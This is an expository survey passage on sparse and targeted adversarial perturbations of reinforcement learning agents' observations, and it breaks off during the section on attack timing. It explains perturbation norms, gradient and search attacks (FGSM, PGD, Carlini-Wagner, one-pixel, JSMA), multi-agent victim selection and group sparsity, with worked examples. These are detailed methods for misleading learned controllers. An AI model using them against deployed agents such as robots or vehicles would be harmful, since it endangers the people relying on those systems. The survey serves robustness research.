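# Sparse and Targeted Adversarial Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning: Definitions, Visualisation and Metrics

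## How an attack on an agent's observations works

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to collect more of them. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions, often directly from images or sensor readings. As with image classifiers, a tiny but carefully chosen change to the input can completely change the network's output. Image recognition researchers named such altered inputs adversarial examples. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that they also make agents play much worse on four Atari video games.

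*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five parts of a system that attackers target: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. Research on sparse and targeted perturbations mostly concerns attacks on observations. In these attacks, the attacker changes only the input to a trained agent, called the victim, whose weights stay fixed.

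### Pong as a running example

Pong is a video game version of table tennis, with two paddles and a ball. Huang and colleagues convert each frame to greyscale, shrink it to 84 by 84 pixels and scale brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The victim's observation at each time step is a stack of the last four frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving. Each observation therefore contains 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers.

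The policy, written π, is the rule that turns an observation into an action, or into a probability for each action. Some algorithms learn these probabilities directly. A deep Q-network (DQN) instead estimates a Q-value for each action and takes the action with the highest Q-value. An action's Q-value is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. DQN tries to learn the Q-values for the best possible policy. Later rewards usually count for less, because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay.

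An episode is one complete game. The agent gets +1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses, and the first player to reach 21 wins, so the return (the total reward over the episode) lies between −21 and +21. A victim that scores +20 without an attack and −15 under attack has a reward loss of 35.

### The attack loop

At every time step of an attacked game, four things happen:

1. The environment has a true state $s_t$, the real positions and speeds of ball and paddles, and produces an observation $o_t$ of it.
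2. The attacker computes a perturbation $\delta_t$ and passes on $o_t + \delta_t$ in place of $o_t$.
3. The victim chooses an action $a_t$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid o_t + \delta_t)$.
4. The environment applies $a_t$ to the true state $s_t$, pays out a reward and moves on to $s_{t+1}$.

The attack changes the agent's observation but does not directly change the environment's state. If the attacker paints a false ball near the bottom of the screen, the victim may move its paddle there, but the real ball stays on its path. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the similar example of a car whose GPS reading is slightly off. The car plans a route that would be sensible from the reported position and hits a wall.

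Their formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, adds one ingredient to the usual description of a reinforcement learning problem: a set $B(s)$ of everything the attacker may show the victim when the true state is $s$. Without such a limit the problem is trivial, since the attacker could simply blank the screen. For a fixed victim, the value of state $s$ under the worst possible attacker then satisfies

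$$V(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

Only the policy takes the false state $\hat{s}$ as input, while the transition probabilities $p$ and the reward $R$ depend on the true state $s$. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) treats the same model as a two-player zero-sum game between agent and attacker.

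Zhang and colleagues also give a three-state toy example in which the attacker always shows the victim the wrong state. The policy that is optimal without an attack then gets zero reward. A random policy still gets some reward because it ignores its input, so the attacker can't influence its actions.

Solving the equation above would give the best attack on any victim, but nobody can solve it exactly when each observation contains 28,224 numbers. Most attacks therefore take one observation at a time and look for a small change that does immediate damage, which requires a definition of "small".

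### The size of a perturbation

Researchers measure perturbation size with one of four norms. Take five brightness values, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7), and two perturbations of them. Perturbation A changes two values a lot, and B changes all five a little.

| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0, 0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B = (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 5 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.1 |

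L0 counts the values that change. It is usually called a norm, though strictly it isn't one, because doubling a perturbation doesn't change the count. L1 adds up the absolute changes. L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares, which for A is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. L-infinity is the largest single change. Which perturbation is smaller depends on the norm: A is smaller by L0, and B is smaller by the other three.

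The measured size of a perturbation also depends on conventions that are easy to miss. A change of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale is a change of 25.5 on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files, and the software library *Foolbox* (2017) divides by the allowed range to remove this ambiguity. For colour images, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) counts a pixel once however many of its three colour channels change, while an earlier attack it compares against counts each channel separately, so changing all three channels of one pixel can give an L0 size of 1 or 3. Sensor readings may have no common scale. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) sets its L-infinity limit in the raw units of each robot's sensors, so its budgets do not carry over from one environment to another.

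A budget is the limit on the attacker, most often a cap ε on the L-infinity size of the perturbation at each step. To compare norms fairly, Huang and colleagues set the limit for each norm to the size of a perturbation that shifts every value by ε. In Pong, where an observation has 28,224 values, ε = 0.001 allows an L2 size of 0.001 × √28,224 = 0.168 and an L1 size of 0.001 × 28,224, or about 28. The L1 attacker can therefore change every value by 0.001 or flip 28 values from black to white. Flipping 28 values usually does more damage because the damage per unit of change is greatest at a few sensitive values, so an L1 limit produces sparse perturbations.

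### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the victim's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the output changes as each input value changes. Black-box attackers have neither, but how much they do know varies widely. Some can query the victim by feeding it their own inputs and reading its outputs. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual number of queries for such attacks at hundreds to thousands per perturbation.

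A transfer attack avoids most of that work. The attacker trains or obtains a substitute network, computes the perturbation with full access to the substitute's gradients, and then uses it on the victim. This works because networks that learned the same task tend to share weaknesses. Huang and colleagues tried substitutes trained with the victim's own algorithm from a different random start, and others trained with a different algorithm. The attacks were weaker when the attacker knew less about the victim, but in most games even those computed on a substitute trained with a different algorithm cut the victim's return significantly.

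An attacker can get a substitute in several ways. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the attacker queries the victim, records the Q-values it returns and trains a copy to imitate them. The 2026 robotics attack needs only recordings of somebody, not necessarily the victim, performing the task safely, and the current observation at each step. The label "black-box" is therefore a poor guide to how realistic an attack is. All these attackers can also rewrite the victim's input at will, which may be the hardest part of attacking a real system.

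### Three ways to compute a perturbation

The fast gradient sign method comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Let $x$ be the clean input, θ the network's weights, $y$ the right answer and $J$ the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from $y$. The altered input is

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

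The gradient $\nabla_x J$ has one number per input value, and each number's sign shows whether raising that value raises or lowers the loss. In a single step, the method changes every value by the full ε in the harmful direction.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the success of such a crude step to networks behaving almost linearly over short distances. In a purely linear unit with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, if every input changes by $\epsilon$ and all the changes push the output the same way, the output moves by $\epsilon m n$. With Pong's 28,224 inputs and ε = 0.001, that is about 28$m$, whereas changing one input by 0.001 would move the output by about 0.001$m$.

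An agent's observations come with no correct labels, so Huang and colleagues assume that the victim plays well and use its own preferred action as $y$. Raising the loss then makes that action less likely. In DQN, a tiny change of input almost never changes which action has the highest Q-value, so the gradient of that choice is zero nearly everywhere. To compute the perturbation, they therefore pass the Q-values through a softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, but the victim still chooses its actions as before. For an attacker who wants a particular action $t$, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the formula $x' = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t))$, which lowers the loss for $t$ instead of raising it for $y$.

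Projected gradient descent repeats the step with a smaller stride α and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{k}, y))\big).$$

Whenever a step leaves the budget, the projection Π moves the result back inside it. For an L-infinity budget, it clips each value to within ε of the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted the search from up to 100,000 random points around the same image. The searches ended at many different points with very similar losses, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence concerns image classifiers' loss on a single input, so it does not show that the search finds the perturbation that most reduces an agent's reward.

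Carlini and Wagner turn the problem round. Instead of fixing the size and maximising the harm, they fix the harm and minimise the size:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_p + c \, f(x + \delta), \qquad x + \delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

The function $f$ is zero or less exactly when the network gives the output the attacker wants. For a DQN victim and a target action $t$, a natural choice is the highest Q-value among the other actions minus the Q-value of $t$, or zero if $t$ already has the highest Q-value. If the constant $c$ is too low, the search doesn't change the output, and if it is too high, the perturbation is larger than necessary, so Carlini and Wagner use binary search to find the smallest $c$ that works. To find the smallest perturbation that produces any different action, the attacker can run the search once for each alternative action and keep the smallest result.

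The three methods need very different amounts of computation. Schott and colleagues estimate that the fast gradient sign method takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, projected gradient descent takes tens to hundreds, and the Carlini-Wagner search takes thousands to tens of thousands. This matters to an attacker who must act at every step of a live game. The older, faster methods are still in use. *RoAd-RL*, a software library for testing agents (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), includes the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent with ten steps by default, and one attack that changes only a few inputs.

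Image files store brightness in 256 levels, about 0.004 apart on the 0-to-1 scale, so a change of 0.001 is lost when the values are rounded. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations of this size often cut an agent's return by half or more, but the attacker has to add them between the image processing and the network, where values are not rounded to these levels. Carlini and Wagner round their altered images to valid levels and repair any attack that the rounding breaks.

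### Why fooling an agent differs from fooling a classifier

An agent's mistake at one step affects the steps that follow. If a paddle moves the wrong way, it starts the next step from the wrong place. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this compounding along the trajectory as the main difference from supervised learning, where a classifier's mistake on one image has no effect on the next.

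In an agent without memory, the effects of a perturbation compound only through the agent's actions, so a perturbation that leaves the action unchanged does not affect the rest of the game. But some agents carry an internal summary of the past from step to step. In the attacks on such agents in *WMAttack* (2026), altered observations feed into this summary, so a perturbation with no immediate effect can still distort a later decision.

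Many wrong actions in Pong do not affect the score. While the ball travels towards the opponent, the victim's paddle can move the wrong way and still get back in time. The standard Atari interface also gives Pong six actions, several of which do the same thing. For example, "up" and "up with the fire button" move the paddle identically. An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim takes any action other than the one it would have taken, so it can have a perfect success rate over a stretch of play without making the victim lose a point.

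Making the victim take a wrong action can protect it. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) describes a small grid world with a reward of +1 in one final square and −1 in another. The best and worst routes pass through the same square, and both leave it by moving right. An attacker who always pushes the victim away from its preferred action makes it less likely to move right there, which steers it away from the worst ending as well as the best. The most damaging attack would leave that move unchanged and interfere later.

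*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) argued that an attack's success must be measured by the victim's reward, or by whether the victim reaches the state the attacker chose. An attacker can bring reward into the search for a perturbation by judging each candidate by the action it causes. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017) samples random perturbations and keeps the one that causes the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state. This method depends on accurate Q-values, and Zhang and colleagues found that the estimates learned during training were often poor guides for an attacker.

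The change in a victim's outputs limits how much reward it can lose, but only loosely. Zhang and colleagues prove that the worst-case attacker can lower the value of a state by at most a constant times the largest shift it can cause in the victim's action probabilities. The constant is $2\,[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]$ times the largest single reward. In Pong that reward is 1, so with a typical γ of 0.99 the constant is 19,802. Returns in Pong span only 42 points, so the bound is informative only if the attacker can shift the probabilities by no more than about 0.2 percentage points. The bound also doesn't imply that a large shift lowers reward, and a victim whose actions change a lot may lose nothing.

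### What "sparse" and "targeted" mean

"Sparse" has at least three meanings in this literature. In image classification, it refers to the number of pixels changed. The attacker in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), for example, may change at most $k$ pixels, each to any value. The equivalent for agents is spatial sparsity, the number or share of values that change within one observation. The share matters because observations vary greatly in length. By default, the few-input attack in Mohan and colleagues' library changes two values per iteration, which is a quarter of the eight-number observation in their lunar landing task but less than 0.01% of a Pong observation.

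Temporal sparsity concerns which time steps the attacker perturbs. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) represents this choice as a yes-or-no function of the observation. The victim receives the altered observation if the output is "yes" and the clean one if it is "no". The rule behind the function may be elaborate, or as simple as the periodic "sparse-frame" setting that Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) use in *ARB4WM* to test robot controllers. The attack rate is the share of an episode's steps at which the attacker applies a perturbation. It is independent of spatial sparsity. Changing 28 of the 28,224 values in every Pong observation gives an attack rate of 100%, although only 0.1% of each input changes. Changing all the values at every tenth step gives an attack rate of 10%.

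In a multi-agent system, an attack can also be sparse in the number of agents it targets. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes attacks that exploit how teammates depend on one another to spread damage beyond the first agent attacked. The number of agents targeted does not measure how many values or steps the attacker alters.

"Targeted" has two main senses, which are unrelated. In the older sense, which Carlini and Wagner define for classifiers, a targeted attack succeeds only if it produces an outcome that the attacker chose in advance. For an agent, that outcome can be an action, a state, a pattern of behaviour or the breaking of a rule. Other papers use the word to describe where a perturbation falls, such as on the ball and paddles in Pong rather than on the empty background. "Localised" is a clearer word for this second sense. A false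 ball in Pong is localised even if the attacker doesn't care which way the paddle moves, and a faint haze over the whole screen can be targeted if it is meant to make the paddle move up.

Even within the first sense, papers use "targeted" inconsistently. Schott and colleagues classify an attack that only drives down the victim's return as untargeted. Qiaoben and colleagues use "targeted" for an attack with the same goal, in which they first train a policy to play as badly as possible and then perturb the victim's observations so that it copies that policy. The meaning of "target policy" also varies. Huang and colleagues use it for the victim's policy, while Qiaoben and colleagues use it for the behaviour that the attacker wants the victim to imitate.

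## Attacks that change few pixels or features

A perturbation δ is spatially sparse if its L0 size is small compared with the length $n$ of the observation. *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) divides the L0 size by $n$ to compare attacks on images of different sizes.

A perturbation with a small L1 size isn't necessarily sparse. In Pong at ε = 0.001, the L1 limit of 28.2 allows the attacker to change a few values or make small changes to all 28,224. A sparse perturbation does have a small L1 size when brightness runs from 0 to 1, because no value can change by more than 1. For example, a perturbation of 28 values has an L1 size of at most 28.

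### Why an L1 budget tends to give sparse perturbations

Attacks with an L1 budget often turn out sparse anyway, because of the approximation that makes them fast. Like the fast gradient sign method, they treat the loss as linear near the clean input $x$:

$$J(x+\delta) \approx J(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to value $i$ and $g_i$ is the gradient there. Suppose the attacker has a total movement $B$ to spend across all values. Each unit of movement at value $i$ raises the loss by $|g_i|$, so the best plan is greedy. The attacker pushes the value with the largest $|g_i|$ all the way to black or white, moves on to the next largest, and stops when the budget runs out. At most one value ends up partway.

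L-infinity and L2 constraints give dense perturbations. An L-infinity constraint lets each value change by up to ε regardless of the others, so the attacker changes them all. An L2 constraint limits the sum of the squared changes, so one large change uses up more of the limit than many small changes with the same total. The best perturbation is then proportional to the gradient, $\delta = \epsilon\sqrt{n}\, g / \|g\|_2$, and it changes every value whose gradient isn't zero.

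The greedy argument holds only while the gradient stays the same. Changing a pixel value from black to white is a large step, and the gradient may be quite different by the end of it. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) cite experiments on image classifiers in which one L1 attack found dense perturbations that an earlier L1 attack had missed. They conclude that guaranteeing sparsity requires limiting L0 itself.

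### The norm experiment and the fake ball

Huang and colleagues compared all three kinds of perturbation on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They attacked policies trained with DQN, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). The last two algorithms learn action probabilities directly. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starts, kept at most three of the best, and averaged each policy's return over ten episodes.

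At equal ε, the L1 attack reduced returns the most. It also transferred well between training algorithms, since for most combinations of game and algorithm, L1 perturbations computed on a substitute trained with a different algorithm did nearly as much damage as those computed on the victim. DQN victims were more vulnerable than victims trained with other algorithms, especially to the L-infinity attack on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

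The best-known picture from the experiment shows a single step of Pong with a DQN victim. Without an attack, the victim chooses a good action. The L1 perturbation adds a fake ball below the real one, and the victim misses the real ball and loses the point. The attack selects values only by the size of their gradients, and for this victim the selected values happened to form something like a ball. So an attack with only a size limit can produce a perturbation that is localised as well as sparse. But the picture covers only one time step, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

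Equal ε does not mean equal perturbation size, so the ranking of the norms is much less informative than it looks. At ε = 0.001 in Pong, the L1 attacker can flip about 28 values between 0 and 1. This is the minimum number that uses the whole budget, since a mid-grey value can move by only 0.5 and the attacker could change 56 of those. Flipping 28 values gives an L2 length of √28, or about 5.3, compared with 0.168 for the dense attack. The sparse perturbation is therefore over 30 times longer in L2, and its largest single change is 1,000 times bigger.

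In fact the three budgets are nested. For any perturbation of $n$ values,

$$\|\delta\|_1 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_2 \le n\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

At a given ε, the L2 attacker can therefore make every perturbation available to the L-infinity attacker, and the L1 attacker can make every perturbation available to the L2 attacker. As long as the linear approximation is good, the L1 attack must be at least as strong as the others. The experiment shows that a few large changes can wreck a victim's play, but not that sparse perturbations do more harm for their size. Showing that would require matching the attacks on a common measure. At an L2 length of 0.168, for example, an attacker who changes 28 values can move each by only 0.03.

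### Searching for single pixels

Limiting L0 directly is difficult for gradient-based methods. The average of two one-pixel perturbations usually changes two pixels, so the set of allowed perturbations isn't convex, and Zhong and Liu note that plain projected gradient descent tends to get stuck in it. Finding the smallest set of values to change to fool a network is also NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. In practice, attackers search for a perturbation that works and accept it even if it may not be the smallest.

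*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) attacks image classifiers by changing a single pixel. The attack uses differential evolution to choose the pixel, keeping a pool of candidates and combining them to make new ones. Changing one pixel moved 68.36% of test images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, into at least one wrong class chosen in advance, compared with 16.04% for the much larger ImageNet photographs.

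*Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) applies the one-pixel attack to reinforcement learning agents. The attacker has no access to gradients, but can feed inputs to the victim and read the probability of each action (for DQN, a softmax of the Q-values). A candidate perturbation of $k$ pixels is a list of $3k$ whole numbers: a column, a row and a change in brightness for each pixel. Each changed pixel can take any brightness from 0 to 255, so the attack limits the number of changes but not their size.

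The attacker scores each candidate with

$$D(\delta) = \max_{a \neq a^*} \pi(a \mid x+\delta) - \pi(a^* \mid x+\delta),$$

where $a^*$ is the action the victim would have taken on the clean input. The victim always takes its most probable action, so, ties aside, $D$ is positive exactly when the action flips. A more obvious score, the distance between the old and new action probabilities, has no such property. If the probabilities go from (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), they change by 0.96 in L1 and the victim still takes the first action. A move from (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) to (0.36, 0.39, 0.25) is only 0.08 and flips it.

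The search uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with ten random candidates, scores them, keeps the best two, and fills the other eight places by splicing candidates together and adding random noise. It stops as soon as $D$ is positive, or after 400 evaluations. This limit is small compared with the number of possible changes, since one pixel in one 84 by 84 frame can change in about 1.8 million ways, and two pixels in more than a trillion.

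Neighbouring frames look alike, which helps the attacker. When Qu and colleagues started the search from the perturbation that had worked on the previously attacked frame, the search usually succeeded much sooner. Sometimes the old perturbation worked again without any search.

They attacked DQN and three algorithms that learn action probabilities (PPO, A2C and ACKTR) on six Atari games, perturbing only the frames on which the victim was fairly sure of its action. In Breakout, changing one pixel per attacked frame cut the return of all four victims by more than half. In Qbert, changing two pixels reduced the DQN victim's return from 10,000 to 0. In most games, four pixels were enough to fool the victims almost completely. A victim that scored higher without an attack was not always more robust. In Space Invaders, the A2C victim started with a higher return than the DQN victim but lost it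 faster as the number of perturbed pixels grew.

These returns are the main evidence, because the argument for the score $D$ is weaker than Qu and colleagues suggest. They use Bellman's principle of optimality to argue that if the victim deviates from its chosen action at any point, the rest of the episode will be worse. That follows only if the victim was playing optimally and the new action isn't equally good. The second condition fails in Pong when the new action duplicates the chosen one.

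#### One pixel out of how many?

Qu and colleagues' abstract describes the Breakout attack as changing 0.01% of the "input state". The figure comes from 1/(84 × 84), or 0.014%, which is one pixel as a share of a single frame. But the victim's input is a stack of four frames, or 28,224 values. Changing one value in that stack alters 0.0035% of the input. Changing the same position in all four frames alters 0.014%, but the L0 size is then 4, not 1. The definition fits both readings because the search variables give a row and a column but no frame number.

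This difference hardly matters for the main result, since either number is tiny. It matters more when comparing papers, because a "one-pixel" attack in one may be the same as a "four-value" attack in another. It would also matter to an attacker who altered the screen itself, because each frame stays in the stack for four steps, so one changed pixel would affect four consecutive observations.

### Short feature vectors

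Many agents receive a list of features, such as positions and health, instead of an image. With fewer inputs, a change is harder to hide, and each input tends to have a specific meaning. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) attacked such an agent with a version of the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), which Nicolas Papernot and others had earlier devised for classifiers.

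The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For a target action $t$ and a feature $i$, let

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\partial Q_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_i = \sum_{k \neq t} \frac{\partial Q_k}{\partial x_i}.$$

A feature is useful if raising it raises the Q-value of the target action ($\alpha_i > 0$) and lowers the sum of the others ($\beta_i < 0$). The attacker picks the feature with the strongest combination of these effects, changes it by a step θ, recomputes the Jacobian, and repeats until the victim selects the target action. The perturbation tends to be sparse because each round changes only one feature.

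In the strategy game StarCraft II, Lin and colleagues found that single features rarely qualify. If the victim seems to have more health, every action looks better, so all the Q-values rise together. They therefore change two features at a time, and score each pair by

$$S_{ij} = -(\alpha_i + \alpha_j)(\beta_i + \beta_j),$$

or zero if this is negative. Take a feature with α = 0.5 and β = 0.8, and another with α = −0.2 and β = −1.5. Neither works alone, because in each case the target and the other actions move the same way. Together they give α = 0.3 and β = −0.7, so raising both features by 0.1 lifts the target's Q-value by about 0.03 and lowers the sum of the others by about 0.07. If the combined α is negative and the combined β positive, the attacker lowers both features instead.

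No fixed step size θ worked well throughout, and a larger one wasn't always better. In the d-JSMA variant, the attacker starts each time step with a small θ and tries again with a larger one whenever the attack fails. The pairwise search suits short inputs, since 96 features give 4,560 pairs to score, whereas a Pong observation would give about 398 million.

The victim was one of five units on a team trained with QMIX, an algorithm that teaches agents to maximise a shared reward. Its observation had 96 features, each between −1 and 1. Lin and colleagues trained a second policy to make the team lose and used its actions as the attack's targets. With d-JSMA, the average L1 change was 8.3, the team's reward fell from 20 to 9.4, and its win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%. Some of the features are discrete in the real game, but restricting the attack to continuous ones made no major difference.

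That collapse alone doesn't show how effective the perturbations were, because this team can barely win without all five members. When Lin and colleagues made the same unit act at random, the team won only 3.4% of its games. Comparing the perturbations with direct control of the unit is more informative. The team's reward fell by 10.65 points when the policy trained to make the team lose controlled the unit directly, and by 10.62 points under the perturbations. Changing what the unit observed was thus nearly as effective as controlling it.

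Lin and colleagues report L1 sizes but not the number of changed features, so it is harder to say how sparse the attack was. Since no feature can change by more than 2, an L1 change of 8.3 involves at least five of the 96 features, but it could involve many more. This change is 4.3% of the largest possible L1 change, compared with 0.1% for Huang and colleagues' Pong attack at ε = 0.001. The attack was still more efficient than a dense attack using an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method, which made an average L1 change of 20.4 and reduced the reward by only 8.4 points.

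### Attacking a few agents of a team

Lin and colleagues chose the unit to attack in advance. Work from 2025 has mostly asked which agents to attack, and how many.

*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy that chooses a victim at each time step and the action that victim should take. The attack is transferred from substitute models trained to imitate the agents. In four StarCraft and football tasks with teams of fewer than ten, perturbing one agent at a time cut the win rate from 100% to 0%. Lin and colleagues' method, which attacks a fixed victim, left win rates of 6% to 32% on the same tasks.

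In two StarCraft tasks with larger teams, the team won 22% and 28% of episodes under the adaptive attack. Randomly perturbing every agent was slightly more effective, with win rates of 16% and 23%. One agent is a fifth of Lin and colleagues' team but only one twenty-seventh of the largest team in these tasks, so "a single agent" is not a fixed amount of sparsity. It is also unclear over what period to count perturbed agents, since an attacker who switches victims at every step perturbs one agent per step but may reach the whole team by the end of the episode.

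Choosing several victims at once is another NP-hard problem. There are more than $10^{139}$ ways to pick 100 agents out of 1,000. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) picks them one by one, using an estimate of how much reward the team would lose with each addition. This did more damage than five alternatives, including random choice, in 17 of 18 tasks, but the gain over random choice varied a lot. In a battle game with 8 of 64 agents compromised, the team's reward was 282, compared with 298 for random choice, a difference well within the noise. With 18 of 144 compromised, it was 505, compared with 731. The most valuable agents to attack were in busy places, such as the front line of the battle or the centre of a taxi map. The attacker takes over the chosen agents' actions completely, so the results show which agents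 matter but not how easily a perturbation would mislead them.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, perturb observations using very little information. They train a network to predict each agent's observation from its teammates' observations, then look for perturbations that make the prediction as wrong as possible. The idea is that agents can't cooperate if their observations are inconsistent with each other. Across tasks from three benchmarks, the attack stayed strong as long as it perturbed the observations of at least half of the team.

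The attacker can use the same network to choose which agents to attack, picking those whose observations are easiest to predict. To test this, Andam and colleagues combined this selection method with a second attack that adds a fixed pattern to the observations. Compared with picking agents at random, the method increased the loss of return by an average of 11.5 percentage points in a food-gathering game and about 6 points in both a warehouse task and StarCraft, though it made the attack slightly weaker in a few settings. Both attacks have an L-infinity budget and no limit on the number of features they change. The fixed pattern alters more than half of a chosen agent's features, so the attack is sparse across agents but dense within each chosen agent.

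Testing a team only with small perturbations to every agent, or only with a larger perturbation to one agent, isn't enough. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments. In most of them, they perturbed either every agent with a budget of 0.1 or one agent with a budget of 0.2, testing observations and actions separately. Teams that coped well with one pattern did not reliably cope with the other. The paper calls the two "uncorrelated", but its test shows only that results correlate less between the two patterns than within each, and for robustness the difference is only modestly significant.

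### Changing pixels in groups

Sparse attacks often change scattered pixels, while physical changes such as a sticker or a broken strip of a screen affect one connected area. Group sparsity accounts for this difference. The attacker first divides the input into groups, which may overlap and can have any shape, such as rows, columns or square patches. The group L0 size is the smallest number of groups that together cover all the changed values. In a greyscale image, a solid 3 by 3 patch has an ordinary L0 size of 9, but a group L0 size of 1 if the groups are 3 by 3 patches.

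Two recent methods for image classifiers work with such groups. Zhong and Liu write the perturbation as the product of how much each pixel changes and a mask of zeros and ones that selects which pixels change. The mask has no useful gradient, so they update a continuous version of it and, after each step, set the $k$ highest entries to one and the rest to zero. If the mask stays the same for three rounds and the attack has not succeeded, they restart the mask at random. To perturb groups of pixels, they use a mask that selects whole patches.

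Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, replace the count with a smooth function. Each group $G$ contributes

$$1 - \exp\!\Big(-\sum_{i \in G} \delta_i^2 / 2\sigma^2\Big),$$

which is 0 if the group is untouched and approaches 1 for any change at all as σ shrinks. Because neighbouring groups overlap, it is cheaper to change adjacent pixels than scattered ones. They report a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

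Zhong and Liu let an attacker change up to 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. Classifiers trained to resist L-infinity perturbations then classified only 5% to 7% of the images correctly. If agents behave the same way, one that withstands faint noise over the whole screen could still be fooled by a few bright pixels.

A gradient attack can also fail on a victim that isn't robust. Against one classifier trained on sparse attacks, Zhong and Liu's gradient methods left more than 80% of images correctly classified, but a random search that used no gradients left 62%. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* combines the two approaches by using the gradient to propose pixel swaps and keeping a swap only if the loss shows that it helps the attack. Among attacks on agents, d-JSMA uses gradients and Qu and colleagues' attack uses search, so an agent that resists one may still be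 vulnerable to the other.

The papers that introduce these group-sparse methods don't test them on agents, and group L0 budgets don't seem to have been used in reinforcement learning yet, though they would suit it well. If the same position in all four frames of an Atari stack forms one group, a one-pixel attack has size 1 whether it changes one frame or four, which removes the ambiguity in the 0.01% figure. In StarCraft, a group could contain all the features that describe one enemy. For a team, each agent's whole observation could be a group, so the group L0 size would be the number of agents attacked.

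The main obstacle is probably computation. In their full evaluation, Zhong and Liu allow each attack 10,000 iterations per image, and attacking an agent requires a new perturbation at every attacked step. A game of 500 steps could therefore take five million iterations for each attack. They run their method with 20 iterations when training classifiers to resist it, and that would be a more realistic starting point for a live game.

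## Attacks that strike at few moments

An attacker can save most of this computation by leaving most observations unaltered. This also gives a defender fewer altered observations to notice. The attack often loses little of its effect, because many wrong moves do not reduce the victim's reward, but the attacker has to pick the right moments, which is difficult.

### The timing problem

*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* writes the choice as a yes-or-no variable $b_t$ for each of the $L$ steps in an episode. The victim receives $o_t + b_t\delta_t$, and the attacker's problem is

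$$\min_{b_1,\dots,b_L,\ \delta_1,\dots,\delta_L} \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{L} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad b_t \in \{0,1\}, \quad \sum_{t=1}^{L} b_t \le \Gamma,$$

where $r_t$ is the victim's reward at step $t$ and Γ is the largest number of steps the attacker may perturb, so the attack rate can't exceed $\Gamma/L$.

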